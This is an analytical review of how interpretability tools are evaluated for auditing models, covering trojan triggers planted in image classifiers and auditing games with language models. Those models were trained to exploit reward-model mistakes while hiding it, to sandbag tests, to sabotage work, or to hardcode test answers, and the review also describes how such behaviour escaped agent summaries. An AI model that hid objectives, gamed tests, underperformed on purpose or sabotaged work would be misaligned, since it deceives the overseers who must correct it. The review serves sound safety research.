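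| Features shown | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

The estimated value for an ideal auditor rose with the number of features up to three, then levelled off. With three labels, an ideal auditor could have come close to the benchmark. The actual auditor gained only 0.02 from them, so most of the shortfall came from how it used the labels.

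That auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, which Guo and colleagues used to simulate human decisions. The same model had written the feature labels. They asked it whether the audited model was "toxic/harmful", but scored its answers against the audited model's training data. These questions are slightly different, because a model trained on toxic comments may write a harmless continuation of a harmless prompt. A person who had seen some labelled examples from each model might have done much better.

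The benchmark is uncertain too. When signals are long texts, each one may occur only once in the data, and a naive estimate of the ideal would memorise the answers. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar signals and checking the estimate on data they had set aside. But they had only two models to tell apart, so an ideal auditor could use any difference between them, including accidental ones unrelated to toxicity. Labels that separate these two models might not reveal toxic training in a third. The method also assumes that the explanation adds no information beyond the input and output, which may not be true when the auditor is trying to work out which model is running.

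A gain of 0.04 on one prompt could still be useful, because real auditors can use many prompts. Suppose an auditor is right 55% of the time from a single prompt, and a tool raises this to 59%. If she takes the majority verdict over 101 prompts and her errors are independent, she will be right about 84% of the time without the tool and 97% with it. The true improvement would be smaller, because the same misleading label can recur across prompts and make her errors correlated. But a test that scores single prompts can still make a tool look less useful than it would be in a full audit.

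Behavioural value can also be negative. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent tried to identify biases that researchers had planted in models for clinical settings. All three white-box tools helped it find racial bias, but one of them, based on steering, lowered its success on age bias by 0.21. Extra information can't hurt an ideal auditor if getting it uses no turns, because the auditor can ignore whatever doesn't help. This agent could end up worse off because each tool use took two of its limited turns and because it could misread the output.

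## Finding planted bugs in image models

Much of the early work with planted bugs used image classifiers, networks that sort photographs into categories. Researchers can plant a bug with a known cause in a classifier by tampering with its training data, and the interpretability tools mostly produce pictures, which people can look at without special training.

### Testers who relied on the predictions

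*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes an early design in which people see explanations of two models that perform about equally well, one with a bug, and choose the model they prefer. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tried several kinds of bug and asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

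Some models had learned from mislabelled photographs, some had random weights in the top layer, and some had to classify breeds that were missing from their training data. The testers rejected all of these models, mainly because the predictions were wrong and rarely because of the maps.

The remaining fault was a shortcut, in which the background predicted the label. In one version, every bird in the training data appeared in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time in pictures with no animal, and the saliency maps marked the background. Testers were still unsure about models with a shortcut, giving them a median rating of 2 with two of the saliency methods and 3 with the third, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model. Most noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some recommended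 the model anyway. Adebayo and colleagues add that people might rely less on predictions in a task where they can't judge the answers themselves.

An auditor often doesn't know what fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this case with three signals: a hospital tag, much like the stamp in the invented pneumonia case, a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. They added a signal to the training images of one class, j, and checked that the network relied on it by measuring

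P(network predicts j with the signal | it predicts another class without the signal)

They counted a network as faulty if this was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

In their user study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on a similar five-point scale. The researchers told one group about the possible signals and told the other group nothing. People saw either the predictions alone or the predictions with one of three kinds of explanation. One was a saliency map, and another was a list of the training images with the most influence on the prediction. The third was TCAV, which measures how sensitive the network's answer is to a concept that the user has chosen in advance. These were the median ratings:

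| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only TCAV explanations led people to reject the faulty models, and only when people had been warned. I don't think the saliency maps were useless, though.

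With or without a warning, people who saw saliency maps or TCAV scores rated faulty models a point below normal ones, while people who saw only predictions did not. The faulty models still got ratings in the middle of the scale, which wouldn't stop a company from selling them.

The maps also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays, plain gradient maps scored 0.65 when the network relied on the tag and 0.56 when it didn't. For dogs, they scored 0.71 and 0.76, so they matched the ideal slightly better when the network ignored the tag. Seeing the tag highlighted therefore tells an auditor little about whether the network relies on it. A map can also mark only what is in the image, so an auditor who doesn't suspect hospital tags may never look at a map of an image that contains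 one.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Its evidence is a score for comparing explanation methods, which can show that an explanation contains a clue to a shortcut, but not that people would notice it.

### Trojans with a known trigger

A trojan, or backdoor, is a planted defect that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer whenever a chosen trigger appears in the input. The auditor's task is to find the trigger. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, used trojans to compare interpretability tools. They started with ResNet-50, a standard classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection, and trained it further on data that contained a few altered examples. They planted 12 trojans of three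 types:

- **Patches:** a small picture pasted into the photograph. A smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog", for example.
- **Styles:** a texture applied to the whole photograph. An image redrawn in the style of elephant skin becomes "ice cream".
- **Natural features:** an object that is really in the scene. A photograph with a fork in it becomes "cicada".

For each patch or style, the researchers altered about 1 in 3,000 training images. For each natural feature, they changed the labels of about 1 in 1,500 images but left the images themselves unchanged. Half of the patches and styles worked on any photograph, and the other half worked only on photographs of one category. For example, a green star made the model classify wallets as orangutans but didn't have this effect on other objects. The patches and styles worked 82% to 100% of the time, and the natural features worked 31%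 to 43% of the time.

The network's accuracy on clean photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points. Ordinary test data can't reveal a patch or style trojan, because none of the photographs contain the trigger. This is less true of natural-feature trojans, whose triggers can appear in ordinary photographs. If forks are as common in ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs as in the training data, about 33 of them show a fork clearly, and the network would label about ten of those as cicadas. An auditor who looked through the photographs the network labelled "cicada" might notice the forks.

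### Saliency maps against an edge detector

Casper and colleagues first tested saliency tools on an easy version of the task. They took 100 photographs that already contained a patch trigger, ran 16 saliency methods on them, and measured how well each map correlated with the true position of the patch. For comparison, they used the same baseline as the 2018 sanity checks, an edge detector that ignores the network.

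Only occlusion, a form of erasure that covers one part of the image at a time, consistently did better than the edge detector. Five other methods did slightly better on average, and the remaining ten did not. Occlusion is known to struggle with very small features, very large ones, and combinations of several. This part of the study had no human participants, so it tested whether the maps showed the trigger, not whether anyone could use them.

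### Drawing the trigger from scratch

Feature-synthesis tools search for an image that makes the network give a particular answer, without needing a photograph that contains the trigger. Researchers hope the image will look like the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools and two of their own. Each tool made 100 images per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best by the tool's own measure.

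Casper and colleagues showed these pictures to ten groups of 100 people and asked which of eight options the pictures resembled. Nine groups each saw the pictures from one tool, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table averages the success rates that Casper and colleagues report for the four trojans of each type.

| Tool | What it does | Patches | Styles | Natural features | All |
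|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Searches for a trigger, with limits on its size and form | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Inner Fourier | Builds an image from waves to excite neurons inside the network | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Target Fourier | Does the same for the neuron that gives the wrong answer | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Inner CPPN | Has a small network paint an image to excite inner neurons | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
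| Target CPPN | Does the same for the neuron that gives the wrong answer | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | Adjusts the pixels of a patch until it fools the network | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| RFLA-Perturb | Adjusts the internal activations of an image generator to make such a patch | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| RFLA-Gen (new) | Retrains the generator to produce many such patches | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
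| SNAFUE (new) | Finds real photographs that affect the network like those patches | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The differences between tools were large, but even the best single tool failed more than half the time. People who saw pictures from all the tools did slightly better than people who saw only the best tool's pictures, but the difference was not statistically significant.

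People who saw every tool's pictures could have done much better if they had known which ones to trust. Their success rate was 49%, while the success rate of the best tool for each trojan averaged 72%. The 72% is somewhat inflated, because the best of nine scores is often partly due to luck. Even so, misleading pictures seem to have lowered the group's success rate a lot. With the strawberry patch, 69% of people succeeded using RFLA-Gen alone and 35% succeeded using all the pictures.

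The group's 8% on styles is below chance, so the pictures led people towards wrong answers. The low score also shows a weakness in the comparison by Casper and colleagues, which had no group that saw pictures from a clean network. Some options may therefore have attracted people regardless of what the tool found.

Casper and colleagues also tried to replace the human participants with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was 21% or lower for every tool, and they concluded that human trials were still the better standard.

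### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a public competition that was based on the same trojans and ran from September 2023 to March 2024. One challenge was to beat the 49% record in the multiple-choice test. The other was to name the natural features that triggered four secret trojans, using any method.

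MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists four successful entries. Yun and colleagues came first and set a new record with RFLA-Gen2, an improved version of RFLA-Gen. FEUD came second. It synthesises a trigger, has another model caption it, and uses an image generator to make a more realistic image from the trigger and caption. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives FEUD's success rate for each of the 12 trojans. These rates average 45%, which is below the old record.

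Nicolson's entry came third. As *TextCAVs* (2024) explains, it produces words instead of pictures. It converts a word c into a direction v in the network's activations, using CLIP and a learned linear map, and then calculates

sensitivity = v · ∂S/∂a

where a is the activation and S is the network's score for the category under study. Nicolson ranked words by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was to them than a clean one. Prototype Generation, in fourth place, synthesises images with as few assumptions as possible about what they should look like.

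These four and a fifth entry, which used SNAFUE, made the following guesses about the secret trojans:

| Entry | Lawn mower (answer: spoon) | Drum (carrot) | Coho salmon (chair) | Punching bag (potted plant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
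| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right. But the two entries that found all four triggers both compared the trojaned network with a clean one, and an auditor looking for natural defects usually has no clean copy.

Some of the wrong guesses may also have been true. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves belong with a punching bag, so these objects might well push the network towards those answers even though nobody planted the association. An answer key that contains only the planted trigger counts such a finding as an error. Pasting boxing gloves into photographs and running the network on them would show whether the gloves have this effect.

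### Recognising a trigger and discovering one

The multiple-choice test measures whether people can recognise a trigger among eight options, but an auditor has to discover it without a list. Choosing among eight equally likely options takes three bits of information, while choosing among 10,000 everyday objects takes about 13. For example, a yellow blob might be enough to pick out a smiley emoji from a list, but without the list it could be any of hundreds of things.

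FEUD's captions show roughly what a person might have written without the list. For the smiley, the caption was "there is a yellow object with a face in it", and 82% of people chose correctly. For the sandwich, the caption described a hamburger, and 88% chose correctly. Both captions are close enough to help an auditor. For the strawberry, the caption mentioned only a piece of fruit with a bite taken out of it, and 17% chose correctly.

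Other captions described the network's wrong output instead of the trigger. The jaguar style makes the network output "vizsla", a breed of dog, and FEUD's caption described a dog standing in the grass. Synthesis tools generally have this problem, because drawing a dog is an easy way to make a network output "vizsla". Prototype Generation's developers found that a category's ordinary features tended to crowd out the trojan.

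The secret trojans came closer to testing discovery, since entrants had to name the trigger themselves. But the entrants were experts using their own tools, and they knew which category each trojan produced. An auditor who didn't know the category would have to examine pictures for all 1,000 categories, at most 16 of which had a planted trojan. They would find many false leads, as would someone reading through 1,000 feature labels.

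Discovering a bug is easier in one respect for a real auditor, who can test a guess. Someone who suspects that forks trigger the bug can photograph a few and see whether the network labels them "cicada". A better test would give people the pictures and the network, let them experiment, and score their final written answer.

### Triggers that people can name

Casper and colleagues wanted to test tools meant for people, so they sensibly chose triggers that the general public would easily recognise. But this choice favours some tools over others. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* told entrants to expect an advantage for tools that strongly constrain how their pictures look, because the triggers were interpretable to humans.

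The success rates by type fit this. RFLA-Perturb, RFLA-Gen and SNAFUE all draw on real photographs or on a generator trained to imitate them. They averaged 71% to 80% on natural-feature trojans but only 10% to 13% on style trojans. TABOR did worse than all three on natural features and better on styles, although the researchers had adjusted it specifically for styles. A benchmark with only style trojans would have put TABOR first. Plaisant's objection to adding up scores across different tasks applies here too, because the overall ranking depends on how many trojans of each type the researchers planted.

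Strong assumptions about what a picture should look like can also make a tool less faithful, because they can produce images that look sensible without reflecting what the network learned. Prototype Generation's developers avoided them for this reason. Their entry came last of the four in the recognition test but found three of the four secret triggers, as many as the runner-up.

No tool in the competition solved the style trojans. The competition report suggests that current tools may be unable to interpret these triggers, or that the triggers may be too hard for untrained people to recognise. To help distinguish between these explanations, researchers could show people real examples of each style and ask them to pick the style from the same eight options.

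### Image models since 2025

Several newer projects have replaced the multiple-choice test with other scoring methods. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) introduces 130 object-recognition models, each with a planted dependence on some visual attribute. An AI agent experiments on a model, revises its hypotheses and describes the dependence in its own words, and an automatic procedure scores the description. This tests discovery on far more faults than the original 12. The agent did better when it could reflect on its earlier conclusions. However, a sentence can still describe each fault, so the benchmark has the same bias towards nameable defects.

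Other researchers look for natural defects in models that handle both images and text. *SpurLens* (2025) ranks photographs of an object by how strongly they contain a misleading cue, and calculates

gap = accuracy on photographs with the strongest cue − accuracy on those with the weakest

A large gap is evidence that the model relies on the cue, even though nobody planted it. *SPELUNKA* (2026) needs neither labels nor a set task. It compares the images a model retrieves for a phrase with the whole collection. It found that one model associated smiling with "good person". The researchers could then remove the association, so the finding was useful as well as measurable. Neither method measures how many defects it missed.

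Some evaluations still use opinion ratings. *HiBug2* (2025) presents a tool for finding groups of images that a classifier gets wrong. In its user study, all four participants preferred the tool to its predecessor on every criterion, but the results don't include how many known faults they found with each tool.

Security researchers often evaluate their methods without asking people to interpret the output. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) reconstructs triggers with an image generator and scores them by how well they separate trojaned models from clean ones. Its accuracy was up to 7.1% higher than that of earlier methods on one benchmark. A reconstruction can score well even if a person couldn't recognize anything in it.

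*Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* goes further from nameable objects.

This 2026 report describes a European Space Agency competition in which the planted triggers were curves in numerical data. Teams submitted a reconstruction of each curve, and the organisers scored it by its numerical distance from the real curve, so nobody had to recognise or describe the triggers. Of the 217 teams, half scored better than a flat line of zeros would have, and 34% beat the organisers' reconstruction method.

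## Human teams and AI agents as auditors of language models

Participants in the trojan experiments looked at pictures and chose an answer from a list. Auditing a language model takes longer and is more open-ended. The auditor decides what to ask, which tool to try, which oddities to follow up and when to stop, so the same tool can greatly help one auditor and be useless to another. Some researchers have tested auditing by giving a few teams of experts several days with a defective model, and others by running an AI agent thousands of times.

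### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a blind auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). A red team trained a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective, and four blue teams, who knew nothing about the training, had to work out what was wrong with the model. This is the model, mentioned earlier, that puts chocolate into recipes.

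Its objective involves reward models, which companies often use to train chatbots. A reward model is a second network that has learned to score replies the way human raters would. The red team invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that tell people to see a doctor. They trained Haiku on fake articles and papers that describe these mistakes as real, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. They also trained it not to admit what it was doing.

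A motive is harder to verify than a habit, so the red team had to confirm that the model had the motive it was trained to have. The team tested the five reward-model mistakes it had held back, and the model exploited those too, although it had never been rewarded for doing so. The model also exploited new ones described in its prompt. After reading a fake news story about reward models liking code blocks, it put a needless code block into an answer about solar panels. Similar stories about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians, had less effect. This is good evidence that a single motive, doing whatever reward models like, causes the habits.

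Each blue team had about a day to explore freely. It then had up to two more days to explain one habit, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and to list other habits with the same cause. The red team counted a report as correct if it attributed the habit to the reward-model mistakes and listed more than 90% of them. Three teams received the model's weights and a large sample of training data. The sample included 4.5 million texts from early training, of which about 450 were the invented documents. The fourth team came from outside Anthropic and had only black-box access.

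| Team | Access | What led to the invented documents | Hours | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | A feature about reward-model mistakes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Conversation, then a similar feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, data, no sparse autoencoders | Conversation, then a text search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Inputs and outputs only | Never found out about them | Over 14 | Over 70 |

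Team 1, a single researcher, gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which sparse-autoencoder features were active. This was only the second such sentence the researcher had tried. One of the features was most active on the invented documents, and anyone who found those documents could easily get the full list of mistakes.

Team 2 took a longer route. Its members listed the model's odd habits and found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed course to exhibit one, for instance by adding a film recommendation to an unrelated answer. Similar features led them to a few training examples from which the red team had forgotten to remove the model's private reasoning. They used these examples to write the start of the model's reply and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling, which revealed more habits. When they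 put all the habits into one prompt, the eighth most active feature was about reward models.

In practice, Team 3 never looked at the weights. It sampled hundreds of replies that began as private notes on what not to mention, and noticed that reward models and an "Oxford study" kept coming up. Its members were about to search the training data for those terms when a search for the name "Carlos Mendoza" happened to turn up one of the invented documents. The AI that wrote those documents had kept reusing a few fictional names, including that one.

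Team 4 noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, but the team never found the cause and identified fewer than 15% of the habits.

### Why the game can't rank tools

All three teams with training data succeeded, and Team 4, which had none, failed. This pattern could be due to chance. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed at random, that team would be Team 4 a quarter of the time. Team 4 was also the only team that had no access to the weights and came from outside the company. Team 3's result is more informative, because it succeeded using only the data and black-box access. The data probably mattered more in this game than the interpretability tools did.

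We can infer very little about sparse autoencoders from the hours. The two teams that used them needed 1.5 and 31 researcher-hours, and Team 3, which did not, needed 10. The gap between the first two is far larger than any effect that could be attributed to the tool. The division into teams also depended on the result. Marks and colleagues had planned only one team with sparse autoencoders, but a member in New York found the documents before most of the others, who lived in California, were awake. The organisers then made Team 1 a separate team, because it had already succeeded, so that the rest could carry on.

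Marks and colleagues later checked whether the winning step had needed an interpretability tool. They entered the same sentence into a program that ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and it found the invented documents just as well. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a summary of the work for general readers, describes a case in which this kind of search fails. An auditor who searches the data for the model's chocolate omelette recipe gets other recipes, but the features active while the model writes the recipe include some about reward-model mistakes. This shows that the clue was there, but the researchers already knew the answer, and an auditor who didn't might have missed it among the features about cooking.

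Repeating the game would help, but people who know the answer can't audit the same model again with a different tool. Auditors' time is also expensive, and they spend much of it on false leads. Two teams looked into answers in which the model gave the year as 2025, and some people searched for coded messages in the atomic numbers it often added to its answers.

### An agent that audits 56 models

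An AI agent starts each run with no memory of the last one, so researchers can repeat an audit as often as they like. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an agent that played the same game with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It solved the game 13% of the time, and often became fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. If the runs had been independent, four would have been enough to include a correct answer about that often:

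1 − (1 − 0.13)⁴ ≈ 0.43

With many more runs than that, either the agents kept making the same mistakes or the pooling lost some of the correct answers.

Auditing one defective model is also too narrow a test, even if an agent repeats the audit many times. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, by planting 14 behaviours in four versions each. The versions differ in whether the behaviour was planted with example conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it, and in whether the training to stop the model from confessing was milder or stronger. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing sources on AI safety, depend on the subject.

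The auditor is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It can always chat with the model under study and change that model's standing instructions, and in most conditions it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must reduce its findings to at most ten guesses. Another language model judges the audit a success if any guess captures the planted behaviour, and gives no credit for vague guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model in each of 13 set-ups, 11,648 in total.

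This design can isolate a tool's effect, which the results from the four teams couldn't. The auditor, models and budget stay the same, and every condition includes ordinary chat, so the difference between a tool condition and chat alone excludes what the agent discovers just by asking questions.

The agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of audits with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best black-box tool. White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing it. On models with the stronger training, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with white-box tools than with chat alone. With honesty steering, a white-box tool meant to push the model towards honest replies, success fell to 22.3%.

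Each tool was used in 896 audits, so the random error in these averages is small, at least for these 56 models. But if a tool suits three of the 14 behaviours particularly well, more audits of the same models would reproduce its advantage without showing whether it helps with other behaviours.

### Two versions of the results

These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The version of March 2026, which Sheshadri and colleagues summarised in a blog post, gave somewhat different ones:

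| | March 2026 | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone, all models | About 37% | 35.5% |
| Best black-box tool, all models | Over 50% | 58.0% |
| Model opposed to AI regulation, chat alone | 0 of 16 audits | 1 of 16 |
| Model opposed to AI regulation, with sparse autoencoders | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

One reason for the revision was a defect that nobody had planted. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model search 11,060 transcripts for unintended behaviour and found that some models continued past their own reply to invent the user's next message. This happened in a fifth of the transcripts, almost always with models that had received the stronger training against confession. On average, 11.2% of the examples in the data for that training had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments.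 In the worst-affected model, the share of replies with an invented message fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

The scoring couldn't have detected this because the judge compared each guess only with the planted behaviour. An agent that reported the invented messages would have received no credit for a correct and useful finding. The answer key for the image trojans had the same problem with boxing gloves and barrels.

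The agent's instructions also changed. In March, they told it to try every tool it had. The revised instructions tell it to keep several hypotheses open, to compare prompts that differ in one detail, and not to use a tool just because it is available. Better instructions can also help people a lot. Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* describes a study in which participants found markedly more bugs in an AI system after researchers told them to use their explanation tools in a more structured way.

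### The model that opposed AI regulation

The last two rows of the table concern a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. An agent that could only chat with the model had little reason to bring up legislation and almost never found the behaviour. An agent with the sparse-autoencoder tool received a list of the features that were active while the model answered 50 general questions about itself. The list included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent questioned the model about AI policy until the bias appeared.

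Developers hope an interpretability tool will work this way. The feature labels only had to lead the agent to a subject it wouldn't have thought of, because the agent could then check its suspicion by talking to the model.

Taken alone, the improvement from 1 to 8 successful audits out of 16 is unlikely to be luck (p ≈ 0.015). But Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case as an illustration from many combinations of tools and models, some of which would show a similar jump by chance. In the March version, this model was also one of the 12 they had used to adjust their tools, including the filter that selects which features the agent sees. A tool should do better on models it was adjusted for, so a fair test of the method needs a behaviour that was not used to develop it.

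Sparse autoencoders weren't the best tool for this model either. In the March version, agents with an activation oracle succeeded in 14 of 16 audits, and agents with the best black-box tool succeeded in all 16.

Successes rose from 3 to 8 between the versions. The March version describes this model as one with the milder training, which the faulty data hadn't affected. If the revised figures are for the same model, the most likely explanation is that the new instructions helped the agent use the same list of features better. Chance could also account for a difference of this size (p ≈ 0.14).

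### When a tool shows the defect and the agent misses it

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. In one check, a language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether each piece of a tool's output was strong evidence for it. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 read all the output at once and made ten guesses about the behaviour, but couldn't talk to the model being audited. Some tools did well on these checks but didn't help the agent in a full audit. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

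The two checks correspond roughly to the earlier distinction between showing a defect and finding it. The informed-judge check estimates how often a tool's output contains the answer, and the ten-guess check tests whether a reader can extract it. If a tool passes both but still doesn't help in an audit, the problem must arise during the investigation. The comparison between the checks and the audit isn't exact, because the checks of sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens used output from one question, "What is your goal?", while the agent received output from 50 questions.

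The gap exists partly because agents don't use a good black-box tool, user sampling, often enough. It has the model write the user's side of a conversation, which can bring up subjects from its training that it avoids as an assistant. Agents typically tried it five to ten times and then went back to ordinary questions, even when instructed to use it often. So Sheshadri and colleagues built a version in which another model writes 20 or 100 varied situations at a time and the agent receives all the results together.

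Having the model write users' messages helped greatly with a model that gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this behaviour through chat alone, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the model wrote users' messages, many of its imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. In the March version, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one model with this behaviour and in all 16 of another.

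Noisy tools can also distract the agent from an approach that was working. The clearest case is honesty steering, which shows the agent a normal reply and a steered one side by side. The steered reply often includes false confessions, and the agent uses its limited budget investigating them. It then does worse overall than it would without the tool.

Accurate evidence can also distract agents in this way. Agents that received summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program, reliably found the behaviours that appeared in the summaries. But they missed others that an agent with only chat would normally find, because they relied on the summaries and explored less.

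The remaining cause is that thinking of the right hypothesis is harder than recognising the evidence for it afterwards. One planted behaviour is cheating on programming tasks by writing code that returns the expected answers to the test cases. For the model with this behaviour, the sparse autoencoder's features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The connection is clear to anyone who already knows about the cheating, but the agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and coding, and didn't check whether the model's programs worked on other inputs.

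This also means the check with the informed judge is likely to overrate a tool. The judge is instructed to reject output that is too vague or subtle for a busy auditor to notice, but this is hard to judge fairly when you already know what the auditor should look for.

Each cause has a different remedy. If agents underuse a tool, its developers can automate more of the work, as with the imaginary users. If the output is noisy, developers need to filter it better or indicate which parts to trust. If agents can't turn a clue into a hypothesis, a more capable agent may be enough, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. A tool's low score in 2026 may therefore partly reflect the limits of Claude Haiku 4.5. But a better agent would also find more behaviours by chatting, so a tool's uplift could shrink even as the agent gets better at using it.

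### Ten guesses and no clean models

Allowing ten guesses makes the task easier regardless of the tools. An agent that never looked at the model could submit the same ten common suspicions every time, such as flattery, self-promotion and political bias. Because there are 14 planted behaviours, each one that matched a guess would add about 7 percentage points to the agent's success rate. Testing a control group without access to the model would show how much of the 35.5% comes from such guesses.

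Wrong guesses also carry no penalty. The revised instructions encourage the agent to finish with close to ten guesses if it has evidence for that many. A company that received such a report would have to investigate every guess, and at most one would be the planted behaviour.

The benchmark also includes no clean models. Every model has a planted behaviour, and the agent knows this, so the scores do not measure how often an agent would raise a false alarm about a clean model. As the earlier example of a release decision showed, too many false alarms can make a tool worthless. Honesty steering would probably score even worse if the benchmark included clean models, because it makes them confess to behaviours they do not have.

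### What changes when the auditor is a person

In some audits, an agent is the one using the tool, so testing the tool with an agent matches real use. According to Karvonen and colleagues, prominent auditing games now measure a tool by how much it improves an agent's performance. But people still make the final decision about releasing a model, and some evidence suggests that they notice things agents miss.

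In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without hiding it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations and a summary report. A researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly, assigning a probability of sabotage above 97% to the saboteurs and below 50% to the harmless models.

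The agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage correctly in individual conversations, but it lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of them. For example, if an ordinary conversation scores 3 out of 10 for misbehaviour and one in a hundred scores 10, the average is only 3.07. The researcher ignored the averages and read the highest-scoring conversations, including those the agent had marked as bizarre.

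This is a good argument for having a person read the worst cases, but only a weak argument that agents can't, because a program could also pick out the highest scores and have a model read them closely. Treutlein and colleagues tested one expert, who worked with the agent's output throughout, so nobody knows how he would have done alone or how a less experienced person would have done with the same material.

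Human auditors can also do badly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a team of three or four specialists had to decide which of five models were hiding their abilities on tests. The red team had given the harmless models odd habits to make them look suspicious. With 160 person-hours, the specialists classified one model correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two that were hiding abilities. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, while coin tosses would average 2.5.

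The specialists also had trouble with a noisy tool. One method used probes, which are simple classifiers, to look for signs of deception in a model's activations. The probes correctly pointed to a guilty model, but they also raised false alarms, and the results were hard to read and validate, which made them difficult to trust. Taylor and colleagues warn that success rates from one team and so few models aren't reliable.

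To win under their rules, the team had to give a probability for each model and support every accusation with evidence that a referee found clear. AuditBench doesn't test this, so an agent can succeed with a lucky guess among ten. A company deciding whether to delay a release needs to know how sure the auditor is, and why.

Replacing people with agents also removes most of the effect of presentation. An agent reads labels as text and doesn't get bored by long lists of them, though Sheshadri and colleagues found that raw white-box output was too long and noisy even for an agent. In *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, Mohammadzadeh, Françoise and colleagues found that the interface affected what people noticed and how they interpreted a model's behaviour. Their 60 participants looked for gender bias in an image-captioning model, each using a basic interface, one for masking parts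 of the image, or one for sorting the captions. Two tools that give an agent the same information could therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to a person.

In AuditBench, Claude models wrote the conversations and documents used to plant the behaviours, another Claude model did the auditing, and another judged the guesses. The agent might therefore find some behaviours easier to guess, or describe them in words that the judge accepts more readily, which is an advantage a human auditor wouldn't have. Repeating part of the benchmark with an agent and a judge from a different company would show how large this advantage is.

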